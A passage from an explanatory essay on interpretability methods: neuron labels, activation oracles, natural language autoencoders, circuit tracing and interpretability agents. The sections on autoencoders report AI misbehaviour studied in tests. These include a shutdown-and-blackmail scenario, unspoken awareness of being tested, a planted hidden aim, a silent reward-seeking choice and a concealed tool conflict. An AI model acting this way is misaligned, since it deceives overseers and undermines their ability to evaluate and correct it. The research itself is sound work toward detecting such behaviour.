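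Richard Antonello, Singh and colleagues then tested the labels in the scanner, using a procedure they call *generative causal testing*. If the label for a voxel was "food preparation", a language model wrote a story with passages about cooking and passages about other things. The researchers presented the story to the person whose brain data had produced the label and checked whether the voxel responded more during the cooking passages. In the three people tested, stories written from the labels tended to drive the intended responses, both in single voxels and in larger regions. The procedure could also distinguish several areas that all respond to places. Labels worked best where the encoding model predicted the voxel well and gave stable results, so we can't infer from this what share of all voxels have a nameable job.

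This test is stricter in one respect than much of the work on artificial neurons, because the researchers committed to a label before collecting the data that could refute it. But they changed only the stimulus, so the experiment shows that cooking stories cause the voxel to respond. It does not show whether the person needs that voxel to understand the stories, which would require changing the voxel's activity.

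In 2025, Singh, Antonello and colleagues reversed the method by starting from the labels. A language model answered 35 yes-or-no questions about each stretch of a story, such as whether it mentioned a location. A model that used only these answers predicted brain responses better than existing alternatives, including in recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. A short list of describable properties seems to capture much of what researchers can currently predict about these responses. Noise and the slow blood signal hide a lot of the rest.

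If a voxel responds to cooking, all of its many cells might respond to it, or each cell might respond to a different mixture of things, with cooking in many of the mixtures. Cammarata's findings are about single artificial neurons and don't show which is true.

Recordings from single human cells come mainly from epilepsy patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a cell that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to other faces they showed. When they tested it again the next day, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, which looks very like one of Cammarata's offshoots. The label a cell gets depends heavily on the sample, since a patient sees perhaps a hundred pictures and the cell could also respond to things nobody thought to test. With an artificial neuron, researchers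 can keep trying inputs for as long as they like and look back through training to see where an offshoot began.

### A test that would settle it

Both sides could accept an experiment in which the people who write the labels don't choose the test. An outside group would draw neurons at random, including those that nobody found easy to label, and collect a fixed description of each before choosing the test inputs. These should include near misses, such as other shipwrecks for the Titanic neuron, inputs that activate the neuron only weakly, and material from unfamiliar sources.

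The explainer should also have to label decoys, which the group could make by combining the strongest passages from two unrelated neurons and presenting them as one neuron's. If the explainer found "one main job" in most of the decoys, the same finding for real neurons would be little evidence that they have one. Random directions in the activations would be a useful second comparison. Such controls matter because common average scores for sparse autoencoders often don't distinguish between features from a trained network and features from one with random weights.

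The explainer should also use the descriptions to predict, for each mode of a neuron, which outputs will change if someone switches the neuron off in that context. If the descriptions passed on nearly all real neurons and the explainer rejected the decoys, Nanda's complaint about loose definitions would be much weaker. If they passed only on strong activations and familiar text, Cammarata would be right about what neurons mostly do, but auditors would still need another way to find out what the same neurons do in the rare cases.

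## Can a network's activity be translated truthfully into words?

A label such as "fish" describes what one unit responds to across many texts, but an auditor often needs to know what a model was representing at one moment, such as just before it gave a strange answer. Many units are active at that moment, so a description has to cover a whole layer's activations at once. Researchers now train language models to read these lists of numbers and describe them in sentences, which are fluent whether or not they are true.

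### Asking questions about activations

An *activation oracle*, which investigators tried on models with planted quirks, is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. Researchers give it a prompt containing an ordinary question, such as "What language is this text in?", and replace the list of numbers for one of the prompt's tokens with an activation from the model being studied.

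To train the oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. One method starts with conversations in which a user tells the subject model how to behave in its next reply, for example, to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The researchers record activations from later in the conversation and ask the oracle how the assistant will engage the user. The oracle receives the activations but not the instruction, so it has to learn to find the answer in the activations.

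Nobody can write such examples for the questions auditors care about most, like whether an ordinary commercial model has a hidden aim, because nobody knows the answers. The oracle has to generalise to those questions from easier ones. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that their own oracles' scores changed by about 10% when they reworded a question. An oracle can also use material from the question to make up an answer. When they asked one about a model's reply to a request for ways to bypass electronic locks, it invented a story about memorable brand names. They had trained these oracles on one narrow dataset, so better oracles may make fewer such mistakes.

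### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues work at Anthropic, and their main subject is a method that needs no questions and no known answers. A *natural language autoencoder* compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, as a sparse autoencoder does, but the compressed version is an English text instead of a short list of feature strengths. It consists of two modified copies of the subject model:

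1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a token, as an oracle does, and writes four or five short passages about it.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only that text and produces a list of numbers, its estimate of the original activation.
3. Training compares the estimate with the original and adjusts both copies to bring the two closer together.

If h is an activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's text and R(V(h)) is the reconstructor's estimate, the quantity that training reduces is

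L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This means subtracting each number in the estimate from the matching number in the original, squaring the differences, adding them up, and averaging the total over many activations.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by trial and error instead, because a choice between words can't be shifted slightly, as gradient descent requires. It writes texts, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to good reconstructions.

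Without preparation, the copies of the model produce nonsense, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore began with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. During the main training, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting far from this style. Its way of describing a model's processing thus comes partly from another model's guesses about what such processing is like.

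The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − L / L₀

Here L₀ is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the text and always outputs the average activation. If L₀ is 1.0 and the trained reconstructor's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders in the study scored about 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and 0.6–0.8 after training, so even the best texts lost about a fifth of the variance.

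### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false text

In the small exclusive-or network, a description can be arbitrary or partly false and still allow perfect reconstruction. Over the four input combinations, the network's two hidden neurons produce only three pairs of values: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). A verbalizer could write "Monday", "Tuesday" or "Wednesday" for these, and a reconstructor that had learned the code would get a perfect score. The verbalizer could also write, for (2, 1), "both inputs are on, so the output will be 1". The second half of that sentence is false, since the network outputs 0 when both inputs are on, but the reconstruction would still be perfect because the first half is enough to identify the pair.

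Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this argument about language models by separating the part of a text that identifies an activation from the part that says what the activation does. Suppose a text says that an activation goes with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first statement may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second statement or replacing it with a false one would hardly change the score. If the second statement does improve the score, it does so by bringing the reconstruction closer to the original activation, and a false statement with similar wording might do that equally well.

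Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor relied on a code hidden in the exact wording of the texts, like the Monday-and-Tuesday code. They paraphrased the texts, shuffled the order of the points and translated them into French. If the reconstructor had relied on such a code, the FVE should have collapsed, but it fell only slightly. Cutting the texts down to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, as expected, because that removes information. Hidden codes are still a real danger, because in some early runs without the warm start, the texts turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising.

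This check can't catch a sentence like "so the output will be 1", which is just as false in French.

### How often the texts are wrong

Some statements are easy to check because they concern the words the subject model was reading. For a prompt about a carrot, one text quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. This is a *confabulation*, a plausible but false claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of confabulations in the texts for Claude Opus 4.6, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

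Broad themes in the texts are right more often than names and quotations, and most false details are at least related to the subject. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a text might include a king from that dynasty whom the passage doesn't mention. Statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true statement from a text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use as a check on single statements.

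So reconstruction does reward truth about the input to some extent. But Šekrst and Geld point out that deleting a related falsehood also harmed reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, which suggests that the reconstructor uses claims that are close to true as well as true ones. These measurements all concern the input. Nobody has an error rate for statements about the model's reasoning, which an auditor would most like to rely on. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, accordingly advises reading the texts for their themes and confirming findings in other ways.

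However, the verbalizer's text depends on the activation, not only on what sounds likely. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer activations that no text had produced. For example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the verbalizer's text mentioned "queen". Over thousands of such analogies in four open models, the text named the right word 80–87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. The rate was still 77–82% for analogies where the added word alone (here "woman") had never led the verbalizer to the answer. The texts evidently follow the activation's content systematically, even for combinations outside the training data. This is strong evidence that the texts identify activations, which Šekrst and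 Geld don't dispute.

### Editing the text to change the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The autoencoder's text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line. Researchers can test whether such a text describes the model's plans correctly by changing the text and checking whether the model's behavior changes too.

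The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the text. They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one comparing hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

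The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may have made that word more likely without changing any plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. A formula in the prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's text and applied the resulting difference to the activation at the end of the formula, odd answers became much more common. Random changes to the activation had less effect. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it must have acted on something that influences the choice of number.

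Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation is causally connected to the choice, but they say it could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. All three might respond to the edit in the same way. The behaviour also changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

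### The replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the autoencoder's texts mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different language, the texts repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

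The model seemed to have inferred from very little evidence that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English for the training data but left the replies in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this.

This kind of result is the most useful to a developer because it leads to a fault that can be repaired. *Would this change your answer?* reports a simple check of whether the search needed the autoencoder. The researchers described the behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for their five best guesses. Opus 4.1 ranked the faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 ranked it first in three and in its top three in six. The researchers knew the answer when they wrote the description, which may have shaped the wording, but an auditor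 could probably have thought of this cause without looking at any activations. The texts may have helped more by making one guess stand out, and the training data then confirmed it.

Researchers checked the autoencoder's texts more fully in a case involving a faulty calculator. They rigged the tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and later fell back on its own result. The researchers then traced the influence of sparse autoencoder features on the reply and found the same thing. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they outweighed the tool's result.

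### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if models recognise them as tests. In one of Anthropic's simulations, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But the autoencoder's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

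To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of the model's responses and had a grader look for references to a test in the matching texts. They counted a conversation if the grader found at least one. By this measure, according to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested in 16% of runs of a test for destructive behaviour while coding, although it never said so. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

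Nobody can directly observe whether the model was aware that it was being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should make this more or less likely. When they strengthened or weakened a direction in the activations associated with being tested, measured awareness rose or fell accordingly. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the differences could have been due to chance.

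Šekrst and Geld object that an activation would pass all these checks even if it merely tracked artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark. There is some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. Real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful also showed little measured awareness, even though they can look much like safety tests. But they don't look like benchmark questions, so the objection stands for tests like SWE-bench.

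The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed in its writing. Sampling only 50 tokens from a long response explains part of this, but even texts for tokens right next to an open statement of awareness didn't mention a test. A low reading is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

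### Finding a planted aim

The team also returned to the auditing game in which a model secretly aims to please reward models. In the earlier version, agents depended on searching training data that included the documents used to plant the aim. This time, the researchers trained the autoencoder only on general text. An auditing agent with the autoencoder but no access to the training data found the hidden aim in 12–15% of runs, while agents with other tools or none succeeded in less than 3%.

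The comparison is impressive, but the researchers had some help that a real auditor wouldn't. They read activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for the biases of reward models. Text from an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the aim behind them. The researchers also revised the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model. That is reasonable, since the tool provides such evidence, but it means the scores can't be compared with those from the earlier game. The autoencoder raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, but not of agents limited to the texts from the first stage of training. Those texts included the planted documents, which these agents often found almost at once by searching.

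### Predicting what a changed prompt will do

An explanation of why a model did something should help a reader predict what the model will do in slightly different circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* tests this on behaviour that nobody deliberately put into the model. In one example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed max and min to a and b and changed nothing else, it made the mistake in only one of 30, so the names had misled it.

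An automated pipeline collected many such cases. An AI investigator looked for surprising behaviour in a model's responses to prompts, most of them from real users. It proposed causes, edited the prompts to test them, and measured how often the behaviour occurred before and after each edit. Another AI model, the predictor, then read each original conversation and a description of one edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would make a large difference. The edits that made little difference were also plausible, because the investigator had chosen each one to test a proposed cause.

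The predictor worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools for reading activations: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the results for 1,294 predictions about Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

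| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's predictions, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The researchers tried more tool calls, different instructions and a second subject model, and got the same result.

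This is partly because the autoencoder's texts almost never connect causes with effects. In only three of 479 cases where the edit did matter (0.6%), the predictor found a text stating that the edited detail caused the behaviour. Searching the texts for every token raised this to 1.2%. The texts usually mentioned both the detail and the behaviour, but the conversation also mentioned both.

A text can also have the right theme but suggest the wrong cause. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's texts were about famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor therefore inferred that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and wrongly predicted that it would do so again after the default changed. In other cases the texts helped, for example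 by showing no sign that Gemma represented a distinction the edit relied on. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The predictor could read activations but not change them or the prompt. Without this rule, it could have run the experiment it was supposed to predict. The rule also excludes the rabbit and reward edits, which provide some of the best evidence for the autoencoder. So the study counts against the narrower claim that a person can learn from reading the texts why a model behaved as it did, but it doesn't contradict those experiments.

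The contrast with the auditing game also makes sense. A planted aim tends to appear in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models when the topic is omelettes. When Gemma misreads a function because of its parameter names, everything relevant is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is working out which part mattered. The study's cases are easier than the ones auditors worry about, because anyone can check them by editing the prompt. A tool that fails on them might still reveal something that no edit would, but there isn't yet much reason to trust it.

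### An improved recipe

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) changes the method by giving the verbalizer activations from many layers instead of one, and a weighted mixture of activations from earlier tokens. For the last 50 steps of training, the verbalizer also gets a reward for statements that another model judges accurate and a penalty for false ones.

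The reward made the checkable statements considerably more accurate without much harm elsewhere. It worked only as a brief final stage, because when the researchers applied it throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. For a notice about an event run by a university's Korean language programme, for example, it described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". The judge could not check statements about the model's inner state, so it neither rewarded nor penalised them. Better accuracy about the input may therefore make the whole text more convincing without making those statements any truer.

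Some of their tests favoured the autoencoder. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English, the period in which a book was written, and the age of a blog's author. It nearly always guessed better from the autoencoder's texts about its own activations than from the documents. The activations apparently carried information that the model couldn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 guessed much better still from the documents alone, so a strong auditor studying a weak model may gain little from the texts. The auditor's advantage would be smaller if the model were as capable as the auditor.

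Another test was closer to a question about causes. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked, then another with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen chose the wrong answer, the mark might have misled it, or it might have made that mistake anyway. The researchers could tell which by removing the mark and asking again. Early in training, the autoencoder's texts became much better at distinguishing the two cases, but neither longer training nor the new recipe improved this further.

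They consider two possible explanations. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, or they may contain it but training doesn't reward the verbalizer for including it because it doesn't help the reconstructor. A better verbalizer wouldn't help in the first case, but a different training objective might help in the second. There is some sign that the objective matters, since the verbalizer's descriptions of how the model solved maths problems improved early in training and then got worse, while reconstruction continued to improve.

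### Text from brain scans

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they turn brain activity into text. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues recorded three people with functional MRI while each listened to 16 hours of stories. They used these recordings to fit an encoding model, which predicts the brain activity that a passage of text will evoke. To decode a new story, they used a language model to propose continuations and kept those whose predicted activity best matched the recording. When a speaker said "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet".

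The decoded text has the right theme, but it gets the person wrong and makes a stronger claim than the original, much as an autoencoder's confabulations do. The blood signal is so slow that a single brain image can reflect more than 20 words. The signal therefore can't determine details such as "I" or "she", and the language model fills them in with whatever makes a likely sentence.

Tomoyasu Horikawa's *mind captioning* (2025) generates descriptions of silent video clips from the brain activity of people watching them. It first translates the activity into the features that a language model computes from written captions. It then starts with a meaningless text and has another language model repeatedly replace words, keeping the changes that bring the text's features closer to those decoded from the brain. The resulting descriptions were accurate enough to identify the right clip among 100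 candidates about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. The method also worked, less accurately, when people recalled a clip. Because a language model wrote the sentences, they are more grammatical and complete than anything in the brain recording.

Tang and colleagues measured the language model's contribution by having it generate stories without brain data and comparing those with the decoded ones. Autoencoder researchers can adapt this control by giving the verbalizer an activation from a different text and checking how often its statements still appear to be right. The brain decoder is safer in one way, because its encoding model learned from real stories before the decoding began and so couldn't develop a private code with the program that proposes the words. Anthropic trains the verbalizer and reconstructor together, so it has to look for such codes.

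Decoders are easier to reuse across artificial networks than across brains. Tang and colleagues' decoder did little better than chance when they trained it on other people's brain data. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an autoencoder for one model usually works almost as well on lightly retrained versions of it.

Brain decoders have mostly been tested on an easier problem, identifying what a person heard or imagined. Researchers know which story a person heard, and can ask a person who imagined one to tell it afterwards. Neither check would show whether a decoder could be used to find out why the person made a decision.

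### What would settle it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the interpretability site Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) ask for tests of these texts that are hard to game. Šekrst and Geld suggest organising such a test by having a report separate statements that identify an activation from statements about what it does. Researchers would then test a sample of the second kind by intervening on the model. Šekrst and Geld also want published error rates, and stricter checks where a mistake would do more harm.

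A decisive experiment would use natural behaviour in unmodified models. Researchers would turn each statement about what an activation does into a prediction, such as "weakening this will make the model answer in English", and write it down before testing it. They would compare these predictions with predictions from three other sources: a strong model that has read only the conversation, texts for the wrong activation, and texts with the causal statement replaced by a plausible false one. If the real texts did clearly better than all three, they would contain information about causes that the conversation doesn't. If the texts with false statements did equally well, the real causal statements would not have improved the predictions.

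Awareness of being tested needs its own version of the experiment, because a belief about being in a test and a reaction to test-like formatting usually occur together. Researchers could instruct the model to end its reply with a particular word whenever it thinks it is in a test. They could then change "test" to "real conversation" in the autoencoder's text, apply the resulting difference to the activations, and see whether the word disappears. They would need to try this both on real requests formatted like benchmark questions and on tests disguised as ordinary requests. If the edit changed whether the model used the word in both cases, and the prompt's format made little difference, it would be reasonable to conclude that the text had described what the model believed about its situation.

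## Can AI find out how the parts work together?

Correctly labeling every part of a network may not be enough to determine what the network computes. For example, the small exclusive-or network outputs h₁ − 2h₂. If we change the output to h₁ − h₂, the result for two active inputs becomes 2 − 1 = 1, so the network detects whether at least one input is on, instead of exactly one. Both networks have the same two neurons with the same labels, and differ only in the strength of one connection.

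Finding out how the parts work together involves two tasks. *Locating* a circuit means finding the parts and connections that produce a behaviour. *Explaining* it means saying what each part contributes and what they compute together. Ordinary algorithms already do much of the locating. People have done most of the explaining, and researchers have only recently tried using AI for it.

### Locating a circuit

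In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher supplies prompts that produce the behaviour, along with similar prompts that don't. The algorithm then works backwards from the model's output, one connection at a time:

1. It replaces the signal on the connection with the signal from a contrasting prompt.
2. It measures how much the model's output changes.
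3. If the change is below a chosen threshold, it removes the connection for good. Otherwise it keeps it.

The connections that remain at the end are the circuit. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete a span of years with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which people had already found by hand.

Testing every connection separately is slow, so later methods use gradients, the quantities that guide training, to estimate the effects of all connections at once. *CircuitKIT* (2026) collects thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms and six ways to check their results in one software library. Researchers can now run these algorithms without writing much new code.

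But the circuit the algorithm finds depends on the prompts. Suppose we searched the exclusive-or network using only the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Since h₂ is 0 for all three, removing its connection to the output changes nothing, and the algorithm discards the connection. The remaining circuit just outputs h₁, which is correct for those three inputs but wrong for (1, 1). Something similar may have happened with Chinchilla, where the parts DeepMind identified performed worse after a small change in the task's format.

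Backup parts cause a different problem. If either of two parts can do a job alone, the algorithm removes the first one it tests, because this has no effect, and then has to keep the other. Several circuits can therefore fit the same behaviour, and the one the algorithm reports depends on the order of its search. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a search that takes interactions between parts into account.

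### Attribution graphs

ACDC finds connections between large components, such as *attention heads*, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. Each component may handle many features. *Circuit Tracing*, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, describes a way to trace the features themselves. In their *replacement model*, a more readable substitute takes the place of the blocks of neurons. The substitute resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce the blocks' output instead of their input. For a single prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and map these contributions in an *attribution graph*.

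In the exclusive-or network, a neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by how much the output changes per unit of activation. When both inputs are on, h₁ contributes 2 × 1 = 2 and h₂ contributes 1 × (−2) = −2. The contributions cancel, which explains the output of 0 in a way that the two labels didn't.

Anthropic used this method to trace the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from these successes. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so we can't treat a quarter as the share of a model's behaviour that such graphs explain. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the work.

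The original graphs also leave out part of the computation. They show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model's attention moved it there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs. The replacement model also only approximates the original model, so anything it fails to reproduce stays unexplained. Each graph covers one prompt, so finding a general mechanism means comparing many graphs.

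### Having AI read the graphs

Even after pruning, a graph can contain dozens or hundreds of features, and a person has to group those that play similar roles. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that this can take one or two hours per graph. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five example texts and then sort the descriptions into groups. This cost 3–6 cents for a small graph and about 60 cents for a large one. In an automated test, the model's groups were about as coherent as groups made by people.

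They also tried 100 questions like the one about Dallas on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The method found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of them. Suppressing this group made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activity made the right answer more likely.

Because the system costs little to run, researchers can use it to search for mechanisms nobody had thought of. Patel and colleagues had it annotate 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, and another model picked ten for people to read. The readers found two interesting. In one, the model under study completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "of the Flathead River". It may have been planning to name a river, though the team didn't test this by intervening.

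The method groups features without using the connections between them, so it mostly organises their labels. This is enough for the capitals example, where the labels almost describe the steps already. On arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the connections to group neurons that respond to the same words in the prompt and push the model towards or away from the same answers. A language model then proposes up to 20 descriptions of each group. Another model uses each description to predict the group's behaviour, and the system keeps the description that gives the best predictions. For eight groups in the Dallas circuit of Llama 3.1 8B, these descriptions scored about as well as an expert's on what activates a group (0.77 against 0.78) and better on how the group affects the output (0.81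 against 0.65). The comparison favours ADAG, because the system chose its descriptions using the same kind of score.

Interventions gave some support to the descriptions. The model normally answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability. When Arora and colleagues switched off the group for naming a capital city, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Switching off the group for Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

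The team then applied ADAG to a safety failure in Llama. A hurried user complains of "ridiculous advice", says that five pills are left over from breakfast and asks for help. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. In tests, 28% of its replies gave harmful advice. The table shows how this rate changed when the team switched off a group of neurons or doubled the group's activity.

| ADAG's label for the group | Harmful replies, group off | Harmful replies, group doubled |
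|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Groups of a few dozen neurons clearly affect the advice, but their labels are a poor guide to how. The "pills safety redirect" group behaves like a safeguard, as its label suggests. "Medication safety deflection" also sounds like a safeguard, but switching it off eliminated the harmful replies. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the harmful replies, although the label suggests it would make the model safer. The labels summarise a group's effect at the start of a reply, which may be why they don't reliably predict its effect on the rest. A developer who wants to repair the model needs to know the effect on the whole reply.

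### An agent that explains circuits

To measure how well AI explains a circuit, researchers need circuits whose workings they already know. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench from 84 small transformers. Other researchers had made each transformer by compiling a short program into a network, then retraining the network so that its weights looked more natural but each part kept its function. Khan and colleagues used the programs to record the functions of 163 components.

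One network takes a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. A block of neurons in its first layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the results.

The benchmark tells the agent which components form the circuit and gives it five examples of inputs and outputs. The team's own agent, HyVE, takes the components one at a time:

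1. *Observe.* It plans some measurements, writes code to take them and summarises the results. In the example, it might notice that the first block's activity differs between "x" and other letters.
2. *Hypothesise.* It proposes a job for the component, such as detecting "x".
3. *Validate.* It designs an intervention to test this. It might give the block's activity on "x" to another letter and check whether the network now counts that letter as an "x". If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to three in all.
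4. *Summarise.* After the last component, it assigns each one to one of five broad roles, describes its job and says what the whole circuit does.

Two AI judges scored the written answers, and the team kept the lower score. For the description score, a correct account of a component earns full credit and a partly correct one earns half.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
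|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct broad role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description score (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that always chose the most common role would get 44%. The description scores measure explanation better, and even the highest is below 0.6 on circuits that average only two components.

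The three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but they did worse at testing them. In a network that flags words common in spam, for example, an agent suggested that one component combined information from earlier words, when it really checks each word separately. The agent planned to disrupt the component and see whether performance dropped, but performance would drop under either explanation, so the test couldn't reveal the mistake. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but often couldn't run them, because nearly half of its code failed.

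An agent can also describe the task correctly without learning how the circuit works. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation step, Claude still described 65% of the tasks correctly and Gemini 69%. They also gave 31 tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described as many tasks correctly as HyVE did with the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 of them. For four of the 31 tasks, it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the network.

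Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a natural circuit of ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Gemini, which had given the best explanations on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook activity that merely accompanied the answer for a cause of it. One circuit is too few for a firm comparison, but the reversal is a reason to be wary of choosing an explainer by its results on artificial circuits. In tests on well-known natural circuits, an agent may remember the published answer, a problem that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines.

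### Turning a network into a program

The most demanding kind of explanation is a program that can replace the network. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automatically extracted such programs from recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers forward as memory. Their co-author Max Tegmark wants to use extracted programs to prove that AI systems are safe. Barez and colleagues trace program extraction to the 1990s, when researchers extracted simple machines with a fixed number of states from recurrent networks.

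The method has four steps:

1. Train networks of increasing size until one solves the task perfectly, then look for the smallest that does.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its behaviour, for instance by rounding a weight of 0.998 to 1.
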